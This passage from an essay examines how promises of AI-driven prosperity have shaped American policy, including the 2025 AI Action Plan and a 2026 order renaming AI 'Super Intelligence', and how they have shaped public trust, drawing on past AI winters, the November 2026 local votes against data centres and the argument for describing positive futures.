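Other technology leaders have made similar promises. Elsayed-Ali (2025) notes that Altman listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs that AI would make possible, and that Google's emissions had risen by 48% and Microsoft's by 29%. We can't tell from this whether the promise made the companies more willing to accept higher emissions, because both had strong commercial reasons to build data centres whatever they believed about the climate. The promise may have affected the public more. In Meijers and Rutjens's experiments, students who read hopeful news about science reported weaker intentions to protect the environment.

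The American government has adopted a policy much like the one Schmidt wanted, but for different reasons. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exempting many data-centre projects from detailed environmental review and loosening air and water pollution rules that slow construction. The administration had already rejected climate goals, so it didn't need AI as an excuse for missing them. The plan dismissed concern about climate change as "radical climate dogma" and did not argue that AI would solve the problem.

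### What the promises changed in American policy

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) examines the language of AI executives and argues that promises of universal prosperity are used to justify huge investments and to make governance seem less necessary. This kind of close reading can show what a promise encourages people to think. To find out whether the promise changed a decision, we have to ask whether the decision would have been the same without it.

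The Action Plan uses utopian language, promising "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. But its three groups of policies aim to speed up innovation, build infrastructure, and lead in international diplomacy and security. The plan's official title begins *Winning the Race*, and rivalry with China explains most of these policies without any appeal to utopian hopes. In January, six months before the plan appeared, Trump had already ordered officials to remove barriers to AI.

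The plan addresses some present harms. According to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, it supports worker retraining, safeguards against deepfakes, and work on testing AI and preventing its use in biological attacks. But it also recommends that federal agencies avoid funding AI projects in states with burdensome AI regulations. This could discourage states from protecting people against such harms.

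The promise of scientific discovery is more likely to have changed policy. In November 2025 Trump signed an order setting up the Genesis Mission, a government programme for using AI in scientific research (Collins, 2025, *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission*). The Department of Energy has since awarded money to research projects under it. However, earlier in 2025 the administration had asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, by about 40%, which suggests that finding cures was not the main reason for its decisions.

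In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order says the new name reflects the "limitless opportunities" the technology creates (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Politico called the order an effort to rebrand AI amid calls to rein in its development (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*).

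The order defines Super Intelligence using the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, and so includes spam filters. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the order changes the government's vocabulary but not which technologies federal law covers. The order also requires the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition by 28 November, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

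In early December, Giella found both "AI" and "Super Intelligence" on government websites. Six of the 12 projects in one Department of Energy announcement about "Super Intelligence" still had "AI" in their names. California's governor had ordered state agencies to keep using "AI".

So far the order has changed the wording of policy more than its substance, but the new name could still confuse public debate. People who want to ban superintelligence, as Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that week, mean a machine far more capable than any human. Under the order's definition, such a ban would also cover spam filters. If the name catches on, voters will find it harder to tell whether a politician who praises Super Intelligence wants better medical software or a machine that nobody can control.

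The administration has recognised risks from AI despite its grand language. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order from June 2026, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but also says that advanced AI raises new security concerns that agencies must address together. Giella quotes Trump as saying of the technology in December that "sometimes it might be too super" and that a little care was needed.

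### What AI winters did to trust

AI researchers have promised too much before and lost their funding afterwards. They call these periods AI winters.

In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and used six rules of grammar. One of the project's leaders predicted that machines would be translating in important fields within three to five years. In 1966, after about $20 million of spending, a committee advising the American government found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. The government then ended nearly all its funding for machine translation.

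In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's main science funder that no part of AI research had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. The government then stopped supporting AI research at all but a few universities. In the 1980s companies spent heavily on "expert systems", programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Many were expensive to maintain, and the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987.

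These cases support the claim that broken promises reduce trust, but researchers lost the trust of funders and customers rather than the public, since most people had never used the technology. Disappointment was also not the only cause of the cuts. In 1969, the US Congress had told the military to fund only research with a direct military purpose, which would have hurt AI in any case.

The loss of trust was also temporary. Ten years after Lighthill's report, the British government was funding AI again through its Alvey programme, partly because Japan had announced an ambitious project. And the machine translation researchers of 1954 were wrong about the date more than the technology. Free software now translates Russian well enough for most everyday purposes, about 60 years later than promised. If the promise to cure cancer is kept after a similar delay, most of the patients who believed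 it will have died by then.

### Voting on data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against the data centres on all but one measure, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes, and five others banned all data centres.

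*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that about 77% of voters overall opposed data centres, and that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures.

Voters' concerns were mostly local, including electricity bills, water, noise and air pollution. Some also thought the arrangement was unfair. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that a tax exemption for data centres is expected to cost Texas, where they were an issue in several statewide races, about $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock people had noticed that officials were closing their schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres.

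The votes show that promises about AI have not persuaded people in these places to accept its drawbacks, but those people may still believe the promises. If AI cures Alzheimer's, residents of Piqua, Ohio, will benefit even if the data centre is in another state, so someone who fully expects the cure can still vote against building it in Piqua.

Opponents were also already organised in the places that voted on the measures, so the 77% is probably too high for the country as a whole. But in a poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, so opposition in that state went well beyond the towns that voted. That opposition also fits with the large majority of Americans who told Anthropic's pollsters they wanted government to help regulate AI.

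To show that broken promises caused the opposition, researchers would have to follow the same people over time. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with 3.8 million tweets that 1.6 million people posted about ChatGPT in the two months after its launch in November 2022. The conversation became more critical even though the early enthusiasts had mostly not changed their minds. People with programming and mathematical skills had joined first and were more positive, while people who wrote for a living tended to join later and were more sceptical.

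Two months is too short for a promise about curing disease to fail, so the study can't rule out later disillusionment. It does show that average enthusiasm can fall without anyone losing trust. Opposition to data centres may have grown in the same way, as people who had never thought much about AI learned that a company wanted to build one nearby.

The expectation of advanced AI could cause conflict even if the AI never arrives. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people's reactions to AI they think is coming may disrupt society before the AI does, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. The paper is theoretical, but the data-centre votes are a mild example. Companies are building partly for the AI they expect to have in a few years, and their neighbours are already voting against the construction.

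### The case for describing a good future

Defenders of positive visions reply that nobody can decide whether a risk is worth taking without knowing what there is to gain. If public debate covers only the dangers, people will in effect treat success as worthless and conclude that no risk is acceptable. That would be a serious distortion for a person with Alzheimer's, who might benefit from a treatment that AI helps develop.

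Fear has led to costly decisions about other technologies. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany quickly shut down a large part of its nuclear capacity. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha, in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), estimated that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that cost came from deaths caused by air pollution. These deaths from the loss of nuclear power attracted far less attention than the accident.

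Campaigners who rely on fear also have to choose which fear to use. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children did most to mobilise them, while warnings of human extinction did least. A campaign guided by these results would concentrate on the dangers that move people, which may not be the largest ones. Politicians make a similar choice when they promise cures because cures poll well.

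The defence works much better for specific visions than for vague ones. People can weigh Amodei's forecast that cancer deaths could fall by 95%, and eventually check it. Altman's 2021 plan specifies a tax rate and a yearly payment, so voters can ask who would pay and whether the sum is enough. A promise of "limitless opportunities" is too vague to weigh against a higher electricity bill. Rama's promise of corruption-free tenders was at least specific enough for Albanians to hold him to it.

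Who describes the future also affects the debate. Company leaders naturally emphasise benefits that their own products might bring, and people who relied on them would hear little about tuberculosis clinics. Patients, teachers and town councils could also describe the futures they want, including how much AI they would need and what they would refuse to give up for it.
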